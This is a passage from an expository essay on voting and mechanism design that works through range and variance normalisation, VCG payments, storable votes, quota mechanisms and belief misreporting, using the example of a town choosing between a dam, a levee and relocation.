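*Normalisation* means rescaling each person's scores by a common rule before anyone adds them, so that nobody can gain weight by choosing a smaller unit. The simplest version, range normalisation, turns each person's lowest score into 0 and their highest into 10, and keeps the others in proportion:

normalised score = 10 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

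Ana can no longer quadruple her weight by writing 40, 32 and 0, because the rule turns these scores back into 10, 8 and 0. But the rule doesn't prevent her original lie of 10, 0 and 0, because those scores already run from 0 to 10, as her honest ones do.

### How scoring turns into approval voting

The town's rule, with scores between two fixed limits, is called *range voting*. *Approval voting* allows only the two limits as scores, so each voter either approves of an option or doesn't. Strategic voters tend to use only the limits even under range voting, which makes it work like approval voting.

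Suppose the town had thousands of residents, so that Ana's ballot mattered only if two actions nearly tied for the lead. Let U stand for her honest scores, V for the scores on her ballot, and P(A,B) for her estimate of the chance that actions A and B tie. Smith (2009), in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*, gives the quantity she should maximise:

Σ P(A,B) × [U(A) − U(B)] × [V(A) − V(B)], summed over all pairs of actions

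The bigger the gap between A and B on her ballot, the more likely her ballot is to settle a tie between them. If it does, she gains the difference between her honest scores for the two. In this sum, each extra point she gives an action helps or hurts her by the same amount as the last. She should therefore score the action 10 if extra points help her and 0 if they hurt her.

If the chance of a tie between two actions is proportional to the product of their chances of winning, Ana's best ballot gives 10 to every action she values more than the expected value of the winner, and 0 to the rest. Her true score for the levee is 8. If she thinks all three actions are equally likely to win, the expected value is 6, so she gives the levee 10. If she gives the dam and the levee a 45% chance each and relocation 10%, the expected value is 8.1, so she gives the levee 0.

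*Preference Intensity Representation*, by Núñez and Laslier, shows that two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots. An extremal ballot is one that is neither equivalent to abstaining nor a mixture of other ballots. In both range voting and approval voting, these are the ballots that contain only top and bottom scores. The two rules are therefore strategically equivalent in large elections, even though range voting offers finer scores.

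Small groups are different, unless a voter knows all the other ballots. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, proves that such a voter can always get the best result available to them with an approval ballot. Ana's scores of 10, 0 and 0 and Ben's of 0, 10 and 10 were both approval ballots.

When a voter knows less about the other ballots, a middle score can be better than an extreme one. Suppose a resident values the dam at 10, the levee at 5 and relocation at 0. She knows only that the other two ballots give these options totals of either 10, 11 and 10 or 0, 11 and 12. If she votes honestly, the dam wins in the first case and the levee in the second. If she raises the levee to 10, the levee wins in both cases. If she lowers it to 0, relocation wins in the second.

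Even when a middle score is best, it isn't always the honest one. In another of Smith's examples, a voter values three options at 1, 0.832 and 0, and faces one known ballot and one random one. In 25 million simulated elections, she earned an average of 0.8512 by scoring the middle option 0.58, 0.8436 by scoring it at about its true value, and about 0.835 or 0.836 by scoring it 1 or 0.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

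Range normalisation uses only a person's highest and lowest scores. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that this gives too much influence to views that sort all options into two groups. They mostly discuss the problem of choosing when unsure which moral theory is right, which is formally the same as the problem of combining several people's scores.

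In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. It therefore implies that Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

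Variance normalisation uses all of a person's scores. It divides each score by the person's standard deviation, so that everyone ends up with a variance of 1. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Dividing by the variance is a different rule, though people sometimes describe variance normalisation that way. If Ana doubled all her scores, her variance would quadruple, and dividing by it would halve her influence.

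MacAskill and colleagues offer a geometric argument that this rule achieves their aim of giving every view an equal say. Ana's three scores are the coordinates of a point in space. The ballots that rate all actions equally, and so have no effect on the decision, form a line. Her distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation of her scores. The rule gives everyone the same standard deviation, so it puts everyone equally far from the line. Other distance measures support other rules, including range normalisation, so this argument alone doesn't settle which rule gives every view an equal say.

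With equal weight on the three actions, the standard deviations are 4.32 for Ana, 4.11 for Ben and 4.50 for Chloe. Here are the totals after dividing by them:

| | Dam | Levee | Relocation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4.32 | 5.54 | 2.43 | Levee |
| Ana reports 10, 0 and 0 | 4.12 | 3.68 | 2.43 | Dam |

The rule penalises Ana's lie, which raises her standard deviation to 4.71, so her 10 for the dam adds only 2.12 to its total instead of 2.31. But the gap between the dam and the levee on her ballot grows from 0.46 to 2.12, which is more than enough to change the winner. Any score below about 2.9 for the levee would have changed it, compared with any score below 3 without normalisation, so the rule hardly protects the town.

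### When variance normalisation rewards honesty

Owen Cotton-Barratt had already argued for this rule in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013), and claimed that it makes honest voting the best strategy if everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. One can derive a version of this claim using Smith's sum.

In the large town, the rule could fix each ballot's standard deviation instead of limiting scores to between 0 and 10. If Ana thinks every pair of actions is equally likely to tie, the sum is then proportional to the covariance between her honest scores and the scores on her ballot. Covariance is the correlation between two lists multiplied by both their standard deviations. Ana can't change the standard deviation of her honest scores, and the rule fixes that of her ballot, so she can raise the covariance only by raising the correlation. The correlation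 is highest when her ballot matches her honest scores, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Honesty is still best when the actions aren't equally likely to win, as long as two conditions hold. The chance of a tie between two actions must again be proportional to the product of their chances of winning, and the rule must weight each action by its chance of winning when it calculates the mean and standard deviation. The rule uses the same weights for everyone, so voters must all share the beliefs about winning that those weights reflect. The derivation also assumes that one ballot is small compared with the total, which isn't true in a group of three.

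All of this is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, because the rule still isn't strategyproof. Honesty is best only on average, over the ballots that Ana expects from the others, and only if she has the right expectations. In the original town she knows the other two ballots, so she knows the contest is between the dam and the levee.

### When people expect different results

Suppose the rule gives the three actions equal weight, but Ana, in the large town, thinks relocation is unlikely to win. She can find her best ballot by taking each honest score, subtracting the expected value of the winner, and multiplying the result by her probability that the action wins. The table shows the results, rescaled from 0 to 10, next to her best ballots under range voting. Each ballot lists the dam, the levee and relocation in that order.

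| Ana's chances for the three actions | Best ballot under range voting | Best ballot under variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 10, 10, 0 | 10, 8, 0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 4.6, 0 |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 2.3 |

Her best ballot under variance normalisation is honest in the first row and moderately exaggerated in the second. In the third, she scores relocation, her worst option, above the levee. A high or low score for relocation would use up some of her fixed standard deviation on an action that almost certainly won't win, so she moves its score towards the middle. She never has a reason to do this under range voting, where Smith proves that a voter with three options never needs to reverse the order of two of them.

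The beliefs that matter here are about the vote. Ana and Ben could disagree completely about the river and still agree, after reading the same poll, that the levee is ahead. But people with very different ontologies are less likely to share these beliefs, because it's harder to predict your neighbours' scores when you don't understand how they arrive at them.

MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that people start with different probabilities. They reply that anyone who combines people's preferences has to assume one fixed set of probabilities, so variance normalisation creates no additional problem. This reply doesn't help the town much, because people there score actions privately so that they don't have to agree on one set of probabilities.

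It is an open question whether some version of variance normalisation could reward honest scores even when beliefs differ. One could calculate each person's standard deviation using their own stated chances for the vote, but people could then lie about those chances. If Ana claimed that the dam and the levee each had a 50% chance and relocation had none, the standard deviation of her honest scores would fall from 4.32 to 1. Her ballot would count more than four times as much, and if the others' ballots counted as before, the dam would beat the levee 12.00 to 11.68.

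### Range and variance normalisation in practice

Jameson Quinn, a statistician who studies voting methods, thinks that voters' beliefs about an election differ widely, and that variance normalisation then encourages a particularly bad kind of strategic voting. Smith's analysis of a large election supports this. In that election, scores can be negative, and the squares of the scores on each ballot must add up to 1. If polls show two front-runners, the best ballot gives one a positive score, the other an equally large negative score, and everyone else 0. Voters whose favourite is a third candidate therefore score that favourite below a front-runner, and the election becomes a choice of the lesser of two evils. Under range voting, these voters can always give their favourite the top score.

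Quinn also argues that people mostly vote strategically when they see an election as a fight between factions, and that factions coordinate. Quinn is objecting to quadratic voting, in which votes for one option cost the square of their number. If voters have a fixed budget of points for this, the sum of the squares of their votes is also limited. The argument that voters will be honest under such a limit assumes that they act alone. Quinn thinks quadratic voting is no more robust against organised groups than other methods and may be more vulnerable.

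A rule can also resist lies better than another and still choose worse options. Range normalisation chooses reasonably well even if everyone exaggerates, because the result is then approval voting, a fairly good method. It still creates some odd incentives. Suppose the town is choosing between two dam designs and two sites for relocation. A resident expects the two designs to get nearly equal totals, and the two sites as well, but doesn't know which pair will be ahead. Her best ballot gives 10 to the design and the site she likes better and 0 to the other two, even if she prefers both dams to both sites.

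Quinn, in *A Voting Theory Primer For Rationalists*, favours methods that use the scores to pick two finalists and then compare those two on the same ballots. One such method, STAR voting, picks the two options with the highest totals. Ana's original lie would fail under STAR. If she reports 10, 0 and 0, the dam and the levee become the finalists, and the levee wins because Ben and Chloe both score it higher than the dam. But she could report 10, 0 and 7 instead, which would make the totals 19 for the dam, 17 for relocation and 16 for the levee. The finalists would then be the dam and relocation, and the dam would win by two votes to one.

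### Averaging people's moral models

Some proposed AI systems would combine models of how different people judge and apply the combined model to each new decision. The Moral Machine, an online study, asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using such answers to estimate each person's feature weights, like those of the labellers above, and averaging the weights across people. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) ask what happens if people misreport their weights.

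They consider a majority and a minority, each made up of people who agree completely, and outcomes with two features. Each group reports an arrow whose direction shows how it trades one feature off against the other. All arrows have the same length, so no group can gain influence by inflating its numbers. The system averages the arrows, weighted by group size. The minority makes up a share α < 1/2 of the population.

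Even if both groups are honest, the minority gets its way in less than a share α of the cases they disagree about, and this fraction shrinks as the groups disagree more. If α is 30%, the minority wins about 26% of the disputed cases when the arrows are at right angles, but only about 12.5% when they are 150 degrees apart.

Strategic reporting makes this much worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose an arrow that makes the average point exactly in the majority's true direction. When the true arrows are at right angles and α is 30%, the majority tilts its reported arrow about 25 degrees away from the minority's. The minority's best reply is its honest arrow, but the minority still wins no disputed cases. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens at every pure equilibrium, meaning every pair of definite reports that neither group could improve on alone.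 They also argue informally that members of a group don't have to coordinate, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups.

An equilibrium doesn't always exist. With α at 30%, there is none if the true arrows are about 155 degrees apart or more, because each group keeps having a reason to change its report. When the groups are closer in size, this happens at smaller angles.

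Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would remove the incentive to lie, but the majority would then win every disputed case even if everyone were honest. Random dictatorship would let the minority decide with probability α. Feffer and colleagues note doubts about leaving important social decisions to chance and suggest that systems built from people's judgments may also need ways for those people to debate their differences.

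## Payments that reward honesty and the common unit they need

Under the rules so far, Ana can change the town's decision without paying anything. If the town can charge its residents, it can set the charges so that nobody gains by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because its fourth condition fails when an outcome consists of both an action and a payment. Nobody would rather pay more for the same action, so some rankings of the outcomes are impossible.

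The usual way of setting the charges needs a *numeraire*, a single good, typically money, that can measure and settle everyone's gains and losses. It also assumes *quasilinear* preferences, meaning that each unit paid lowers a person's total by the same amount, whatever the group chooses. For now, suppose each point on a resident's ballot is worth a thousand euros to that resident. If the group chooses action a and a resident pays t thousand euros, that resident's total is s(a) − t.

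### The VCG mechanism

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism* charges each person the loss their report causes the others. It has a choice rule and a payment rule:

1. Choose the action a* with the highest total of reported scores.
2. For each person i, find the highest total the others could have had if i's ballot hadn't counted. Subtract the total the others get from a*. Person i pays the difference.

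If ŝⱼ(a) is the score that person j reports for action a, the payment is

tᵢ = max_a Σ_{j≠i} ŝⱼ(a) − Σ_{j≠i} ŝⱼ(a*)

When everyone in the town is honest, the levee wins with a total score of 24. Without Ben's ballot, the dam would have won 19 to 18, so his ballot lowers Ana and Chloe's combined score by 1, and he pays €1,000. That leaves him with 5, compared with the 0 he would have had from the dam. Ana and Chloe pay nothing because the levee would still have won without either one's ballot.

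To see why honesty is a best reply, write out what Ana ends up with:

s_Ana(a*) + Σ_{j≠Ana} ŝⱼ(a*) − max_a Σ_{j≠Ana} ŝⱼ(a)

Her ballot can't affect the last term, so she wants the town to choose the action that maximises the first two terms together. The choice rule does this if she reports her true scores, whether or not the others are honest.

In effect, the others' ballots set a price for each action, and Ana's ballot picks an action. The table shows her prices, in thousands of euros, and the points she would have left after paying. The last column applies if Ana cares less about money.

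| | Others' total | Price to Ana | Left if €1,000 is worth 1 point | Left if €1,000 is worth 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 9 | 7 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Levee | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Relocation | 10 | 6 | −6 | −0.6 |

If Ana gives the levee 0, as she did before, she gets the dam but pays €7,000 for it. Her lie leaves her with 3 instead of 8.

What the town does with the money can affect whether people score honestly. If it split Ben's €1,000 equally between Ana and Chloe, Ana could gain by scoring the dam 12 instead of 10. The levee would still win, but Ben would have to pay €3,000, and Ana's share would rise from €500 to €1,500.

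VCG also protects only against people who lie on their own. Wagner and Meir (2023) note in *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* that groups can manipulate it easily. If Chloe scored the levee 11 instead of 10, the dam and the levee would tie without Ben's ballot, and he would pay nothing. Chloe would still pay nothing, so Ben could offer her part of what he saved.

Few other strategyproof mechanisms with payments exist. Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, sets out the main result, which Kevin Roberts published in 1979. Take a mechanism that doesn't use chance and under which each of three or more options can win. If people may have any quasilinear preferences, the mechanism is strategyproof only if it picks the action with the highest value of

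Σᵢ wᵢ ŝᵢ(a) + c(a)

where the weights wᵢ and the constants c(a) are fixed in advance. The payments are then VCG payments adjusted for these weights, apart from a possible extra amount that doesn't depend on the payer's own report. A rule that normalises scores before adding them does not have this form, because its weights depend on the ballots, so no payments can make it strategyproof. If the town may not charge anyone, only the rules that give all the weight to one person are left, which brings back the dictator.

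### When a point is not worth a thousand euros

If Ana values a thousand euros at only 0.1 points, she again gains by lying. The €7,000 she pays for the dam is worth 0.7 points to her, so she ends up with 9.3 points, compared with 8 if she is honest. The town meant the payment to take away seven points, but it would do so only if she valued a thousand euros at one point.

The town can fix this by asking for bids in euros. If Ana is honest, she then bids €100,000 for the dam, €80,000 for the levee and €0 for relocation. The dam wins by €109,000 to €96,000. Ana still pays €7,000, because her prices depend only on the other ballots, and she keeps 9.3, the same as when she lied.

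Honest bids are a best choice again, but the rule no longer maximises the sum of the scores. The town builds the dam, which has a total score of 19, although the levee has 24. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) covers this case, in which each person loses a fixed number of points per euro but that number differs between people. VCG then maximises total *willingness to pay*, where a person's willingness to pay for an action is the most they could pay for it before preferring their least favourite action for free.

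Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as on what people want. If Ana were poor and each thousand euros were worth 2 points to her, she would bid 5, 4 and 0, and the levee would win by 20 to 14, even though her beliefs about the river and her scores for the actions had not changed. No resident has a reason to lie in either case, so a town that objects to this result is objecting to the decision rule, not to its incentives.

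Roberts' weights can solve this problem if the town knows Ana's rate. It could count each of her euros as a tenth of a euro, so her bids enter the total as 10, 8 and 0. The mechanism divides her payment by the same weight, which raises the price of the dam to €70,000, a sum worth 7 points to her. The levee wins, and honesty is still her best strategy. But the weights must be fixed in advance, so the town has to learn her rate from something other than her report.

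The rate also depends on the scale of her scores, which has no natural unit. We can infer from her choices between actions and sums of money what she would pay for the dam, but not how much one of her points should count relative to one of Ben's.

### When the worth of money depends on the action

In both examples, a thousand euros was worth the same number of points to Ana whatever the town built. This assumption is often false when the sums are large. Firms that bid for radio spectrum, for example, often have to borrow at substantial interest, and a firm that pays more for its licence has less left to build the network that would make the licence valuable (Malik and Mishra, 2020, *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions*).

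Ma and colleagues show that VCG can handle some of this, as long as the extra amount a person would pay for one action over another doesn't depend on how much she is already paying. They call such preferences *parallel*. Someone may care less about money when she is happier and still have parallel preferences, if the effect depends only on how happy she is and not on which action made her happy.

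A resident with Ana's scores might have to raise her floors and buy insurance if the town built the levee. Each thousand euros would then be worth 2 points to her with the levee and 1 point with the dam. If the levee were free, she would pay up to €2,000 to have the dam instead. If the levee cost her €3,000, she would pay up to €8,000 for the dam, which is €5,000 more than the levee's cost. Her preferences are therefore not parallel, and no single list of three bids describes them.

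Suppose this resident takes Ana's place and honestly reports her willingness to pay, 10 for the dam and 4 for the levee, and that Chloe scores the levee 8 instead of 10. The dam wins 19 to 18, and the resident pays €5,000 for it and keeps 5 points. If she had claimed 8 for the levee, it would have won 22 to 19, and she would have paid nothing and kept 8 points.

No better set of charges solves this in general. Ma and colleagues consider groups in which people may have any quasilinear preferences, and all of them, or all but one, may also have at least one preference that isn't parallel. They show that a *fixed-price dictatorship*, in which one person chooses from a price list that never changes, is the only mechanism that is strategyproof, doesn't use chance, lets each of three or more options win, never pays anyone, and never leaves people worse off than with their least favourite option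 for free. The result holds even without the last two requirements if a euro can be worth either of two amounts to each person under each action, however close those amounts are.

A town that knew its residents' finances might avoid this result by ruling out some of these preferences. This would be harder if the value of money depended on hidden variables, because the town would have to know what each resident expects to need money for after each action.

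Malik and Mishra found an exception in auctions where each bidder regards every bundle of goods as either acceptable or unacceptable. A version of VCG based on willingness to pay is then strategyproof and efficient, provided that bidders would pay more for an acceptable bundle if they were richer. Allowing even one finer-grained preference of a fairly ordinary kind makes it impossible again to have both properties. Ana's preferences are finer-grained, since she scores three actions 10, 8 and 0.

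Some people may be unwilling to trade certain outcomes for any amount of money. Wagner and Meir point out that subtracting a payment from a benefit can be meaningless if the benefit isn't financial or is hard to express in money. Ma and colleagues assume that everyone would rather have their least favourite option for free than pay some sufficiently large sum for another. Ben wouldn't meet this condition if he thought no amount of money could outweigh the wrong a dam would do to the river.

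### Payments that turn into bets

The value of a payment can also depend on what the payer believes. Suppose the town charged Ana for the dam only if it later failed. She is sure it would hold, so she would expect to pay nothing, however large the charge, and her lie would get her the full 10 points. A charge paid in riverside land would have a similar flaw, because Ana would expect the land to be worth more behind a dam than behind a levee that she thinks has a 0.2 chance of failing.

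A *state* is a full description of how everything uncertain turns out, drawn from a list everyone shares. Payments that depend on the state become bets when people disagree about how likely the states are. Say Chloe gives the levee a 0.4 chance of failing, while Ana still gives it 0.2. Ana could sell Chloe €300 tickets that each pay €1,000 if the levee fails. Ana expects to pay out €200 per ticket, and Chloe expects to receive €400, so each expects to gain €100 per ticket.

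If they traded 100 tickets, each would expect to gain €10,000, or 10 points at the original rate. The levee's total would rise from 24 to 44, although the tickets only move money from one of them to the other. With 200 tickets it would reach 64. If the two agreed about the dam, its total would not rise in this way. A mechanism that allowed these payments and added up everyone's expected gains would therefore favour the actions that people disagree about most. The duel in the first section had the same problem, and in both cases it arises without anyone lying.

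Payments in cash at the time of the decision avoid most of this problem, but not all of it, because people can also disagree about what cash will be worth after each action. Someone who thinks that damming the river will cause a disaster that makes money useless won't mind being charged for the dam.

### A different penalty for each person

Nehama disputes that honesty depends on a common unit. The proof that honesty is a best reply under VCG only subtracts Ana's payment from Ana's own score, so it doesn't rely on people being able to transfer money between them, as textbook explanations often do. According to Nehama, the proof requires each person's preferences to be separable, so that they amount to a value for the action minus a cost for the payment. It also requires that whoever runs the mechanism can fine each person on a continuous scale. The fines can be in different currencies, or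 in goods that have nothing in common.

For example, Ana and Chloe could pay in euros, at the original rate of one point per thousand, while Ben contributes days of work at the town library. He would work up to 60 days to get the levee instead of the dam, and up to 100 to get relocation instead of the dam. If the town counts a day as 0.1 points, his bids count as 6 and 10 points. The levee wins, and Ben owes 10 days of work. He has no reason to lie, and nobody had to work out what a day of his time is worth to him in euros.

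Nehama extends Roberts' theorem to this setting. Value minus payment only has to describe people's preferences among outcomes above some threshold, such as those they would find acceptable. If people with such preferences can place any values on the options, and no one has to pay more than an option is worth to them, the strategyproof mechanisms are again those that maximise a weighted sum.

So the town doesn't need a numeraire to make honesty each resident's best choice, but it still needs one, or some substitute, to decide how much each resident's wishes count. If it counted a day of Ben's work as 0.01 points, the dam would win by 19 to 18.6. Ben still couldn't gain by exaggerating, because he would owe 100 days of work for the levee, which is worth only 60 days to him. Honesty is best at either rate, but the rate changes which project wins, and the residents' reports don't show which rate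 is right.

Nehama also notes that a balanced budget becomes harder to define, since days of work and euros can't be added together. And separability has to hold within each person's own world model. If Ben believed that a dam would shorten his life, a day of work would be a greater burden to him after a dam than after a levee, and the town would have to charge him in something else.

### Adjusting the charge to known attitudes to money

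If the town knows how a payment affects someone's score, it can choose a payment that lowers the score by the right amount. Wagner and Meir design a mechanism that does this for residents who decide together how much tax to pay and how to divide the revenue among public services. It calculates each person's VCG charge in points, then converts it into the sum of money that would lower that person's score by that many points. If paying z thousand euros lowered Ana's score by √z points, for example, a charge of 7 points would be €49,000.

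Each person's ideal budget includes a tax, so the mechanism uses that budget to calculate how much they care about money. In one of Wagner and Meir's examples, the benefit of a service grows with the logarithm of spending, and the cost of a tax grows with its square root. A resident whose ideal tax is 100 therefore cares twice as much about money, relative to public services, as one whose ideal tax is 400.

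This works only if the town knows the shape of these curves in advance, which Wagner and Meir call an obvious shortcoming of their model. People can differ in how much weight they give to each service and to money, but everyone's curves have the same shape. The model also requires each person's weights on the services to add up to 1. This normalisation settles by assumption how one person's points compare with another's.

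The choice between a dam, a levee and relocation doesn't include a tax, so the town can't learn from it how much Ana cares about money. If the town asked her directly, she could lower her charge by exaggerating how much she cares.

### Tokens and storable votes

A town that doesn't want to charge money could give everyone the same number of tokens, but these deter lying only if people would like to keep them for something else. If the town has only one decision to make, Ana loses nothing by spending her tokens, so her lie would again be worth the full 10 points.

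Braverman (2021), in *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, charges VCG prices in tokens over many rounds. In each round, people choose how much weight their preferences should get, and a program looks for an outcome with a high weighted total and calculates the prices. The result is the whole sequence of outcomes. A person's regret is how much more they could have gained by spending their tokens in the best way in hindsight. If scores run from 0 to 1 and an honest person's regret is at most ε, no misreport could have gained them more than 2ε, given the options they had. Regret isn't guaranteed to be low, but people can check it once the rounds are over.

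Low regret is difficult to achieve because people have to know what their tokens will buy later. Suppose a token buys one point in the first half of the year and, with equal chances, either two points or nothing in the second half. No matter how Ana divides her tokens between the two halves, in at least one of these cases she gets at least a third fewer points than she could have.

The town would therefore have to know how many decisions are coming, and the residents would need a good idea of how much they will care about each. Their world models also affect how many tokens they save, since someone who expects the river to destroy the town next spring has no reason to save any for the following summer.

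The economist Alessandra Casella proposed *storable votes*, a simpler version of the same idea. Each voter has a fixed number of votes to distribute across several issues, as *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) describes. This lets people show what they care about most, but they still have reasons to vote strategically. If Ana cared three times as much about keeping the school open as about the river, she might honestly give the school three of her four votes. But if she expected everyone else to vote to keep the school, she would do better to put all four on the river.

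Rafael Hortala-Vallve proved that no design can completely remove such incentives to misreport. As Ball and Kattwinkel report, his result covers any finite number of similar decisions between two options, without payments. In that setting, only trivial rules make honesty a best choice whatever the others' preferences are, assuming the others are honest too. To use storable votes, a town has to fix the list of issues in advance, and voters have to guess how close each vote will be.

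### Linking many decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) describes a mechanism in which people who exaggerate in one decision give up the chance to make the same claim in another. In the paper's example, two people choose between options a and b. Each person's preference for b over a is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. With a single decision, someone whose preference is 1 would always claim 2. With many such decisions, the mechanism can require each person to report each of the four numbers equally often. It then treats the reports as true and picks the option with the higher total in each decision.

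Someone who reports a 2 when her true score is 1 has one fewer 2 to use on a decision where her true score is 2. She does best to save her strongest reports for the decisions she cares about most, so she only compares her own preferences with each other. The mechanism doesn't need money or a way to compare her points with another person's. Someone still has to choose the rule that turns the reports into decisions, and in this example that rule adds two people's numbers.

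People's real preferences won't match the quota exactly, so they sometimes have to lie. Suppose someone's preferences in four decisions are 2, 2, 1 and −1, but she has to report 2, 1, −1 and −2 once each. She could tell a single lie by reporting −2 for one of the decisions she values at 2, but she would then back the wrong option as strongly as possible in a decision that matters a lot to her. If the other person's reports are equally likely to be any of the four numbers, she does better with three smaller lies, reporting 2, 1, −1 and −2 in that order.

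Jackson and Sonnenschein's definition of approximate honesty allowed only as many lies as the quota makes unavoidable. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected this by showing that the definition has to allow more lies. The main theorem still holds, so as the number of decisions K grows, the share of lies shrinks towards zero and people's average results approach those of the intended rule. Jackson and Sonnenschein put the distance from full efficiency at roughly 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many decisions.

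Ball and Kattwinkel work out how well quotas perform when the number of decisions is limited. If a doctor has to prescribe three drugs to 200 patients according to a quota, at most 10% of the patients can be expected to get the wrong drug. If the doctor has many patients and the quota underestimates the need for one drug by 1 percentage point, fewer than 2% will get the wrong one. No other mechanism without payments can guarantee fewer errors. With enough decisions, quotas can support exactly the same choice rules as payments can in a single decision. Quotas also work for a broad range of beliefs people might have about one another, because everyone knows that the others have to meet their quotas too.

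Whoever sets the quotas has to know how often each person will hold each preference. There must also be many similar, independent decisions, and how much someone cares about one must not depend on the result of another. Jackson and Sonnenschein also require the intended rule to be efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected result without lowering someone else's.

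A town makes few decisions like the one between a dam, a levee and relocation. Even if it made many, Ben's world model would probably affect all his preferences about the river in the same way, so they wouldn't be independent. If the town made four decisions about whether to build a dam, and Ben's preference for building was −2 each time, the quota would make him report −2, −1, 1 and 2, so he would have to support one dam as strongly as he opposed another.

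## Misreporting beliefs instead of values

Ana gets the dam if she brings her reported score for the levee below 3. She can claim that the levee has less than a 0.3 chance of holding, or she can keep the chance at 0.8 and claim to value a standing levee at less than 3.75, perhaps by saying that it would cut the town off from its river. She can also tell a smaller lie about each.

| | Chance that the levee holds | Value if it holds | Score |
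|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Lie about the belief | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Lie about the value | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

The town's mechanism receives only the last column, so it can't distinguish the three lies. If it only adds up scores, this doesn't matter, because all three have the same effect.

The difference matters if the town collects beliefs separately. It might ask everyone for the levee's chance of holding and use the average answer to work out everyone's score. Ana could then change everyone's score by lying about the chance, but only her own by lying about the value.

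Ana can tip the decision with a much smaller lie if other residents learn from her. Suppose Chloe trusts Ana's judgement of levees and would get nothing from one that failed, so she scales her score for the levee in proportion to the chance Ana gives of it holding. If Ana claims 0.55, her own score falls to 5.5 and Chloe's falls from 10 to about 6.9. The levee's total is then 18.4, and the dam wins with 19.

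Finally, events can provide evidence against a stated belief. If a levee survives several large floods, a claim that it had a 0.2 chance of holding looks doubtful, although one outcome rarely settles whether the claim was honest. Floods don't provide evidence about Ana's values, such as whether she minds being cut off from the river.

People with opposed values have a reason to mislead one another. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, consider a community that votes on a housing tax without knowing whether it will raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it raises rents, and tenants want it if it lowers them. Each resident has a private hunch about the effect. If everyone shared their hunches honestly, a large community could work out the effect, and the larger group would get its way. The smaller group therefore prefers that the others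 not find out. If the larger group is big enough, a mechanism exists in which honest reporting is an equilibrium, even when residents can coordinate their lies. If the two groups are close in size, then under mild technical assumptions no mechanism reliably gives the majority what it would want if it knew the effect.

Even people who want the same thing may not report their hunches truthfully. In another of Deng and colleagues' examples, all the residents are landlords who want higher rents. Each has a 0.9 chance of guessing the tax's effect correctly if it would raise rents, but only a 0.6 chance if it would lower them. Suppose there are eleven landlords, both effects are equally likely at the start, and ten of them vote according to their hunches. The eleventh landlord's vote matters only if the others split five to five, which is about 135 times as likely if the tax would lower rents than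 if it would raise them. The eleventh landlord should therefore vote against the tax, even if their own hunch is that rents will rise.

### When everyone wants the same thing

In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) isolate lies about beliefs by assuming that everyone has the same values. In their main example, a group averages its members' stated probabilities and uses the average to divide its money between assets that pay off in different states.

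A version for the town has only two states: the next flood will come either from the river or from the sea. The town divides its budget between defences on the two sides, and money spent on the wrong side does nothing. Everyone agrees that the benefit is the logarithm of the share spent on the right side, so doubling that share always adds the same amount. If the town spends a share g on the river side, a resident who gives a river flood probability p expects a benefit of

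p ln g + (1 − p) ln(1 − g)

The slope of this expression is p/g − (1 − p)/(1 − g), which is zero when g = p. Each resident therefore wants the town to spend a share equal to their own probability. The town spends a share equal to the group's probability, so each resident wants the group's probability to match their own.

Suppose Ana and Chloe are the only residents. Ana gives a river flood a 0.6 chance and Chloe gives it 0.8. If both are honest, the average is 0.7, which is too high for Ana and too low for Chloe. Ana can bring it down to 0.6 by reporting 0.4. To raise it to 0.8, Chloe would have to report 1.2, so she reports the maximum of 1. Ana then reports 0.2, which makes the average 0.6 again. Chloe would still like a higher average but can't report more than 1, and Ana has the average she wants, so neither has a reason to change.

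The group ends up with Ana's belief, and the reports of 0.2 and 1 make a modest disagreement look large. If the true beliefs were 0.45 and 0.55, the reports would be 0 and 1, and the group's belief would be 0.5. With two people, the group's belief is always the median of their two true beliefs and 0.5.

With n people and two states, the group's belief in equilibrium is

median(p₁, …, pₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n)

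The evenly spaced values come from the exaggeration. People report 1 if they think the group's belief is too low and 0 if they think it is too high. The average is then the share of people who want it higher, unless someone is exactly satisfied and reports a number in between. Suppose a hundred people have true beliefs spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.7. About 64 of them report 1 and 36 report 0, so the group's belief is about 0.64. Averaging honest reports would have given 0.65, so the group's belief is still reasonable, but the individual reports are useless to anyone who wants to learn from them.

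The town could get the same result without the lies. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median rule stays strategyproof for single-peaked preferences when it includes fixed values alongside the reports. If the town announced the formula above as its rule, each resident could report their true belief.

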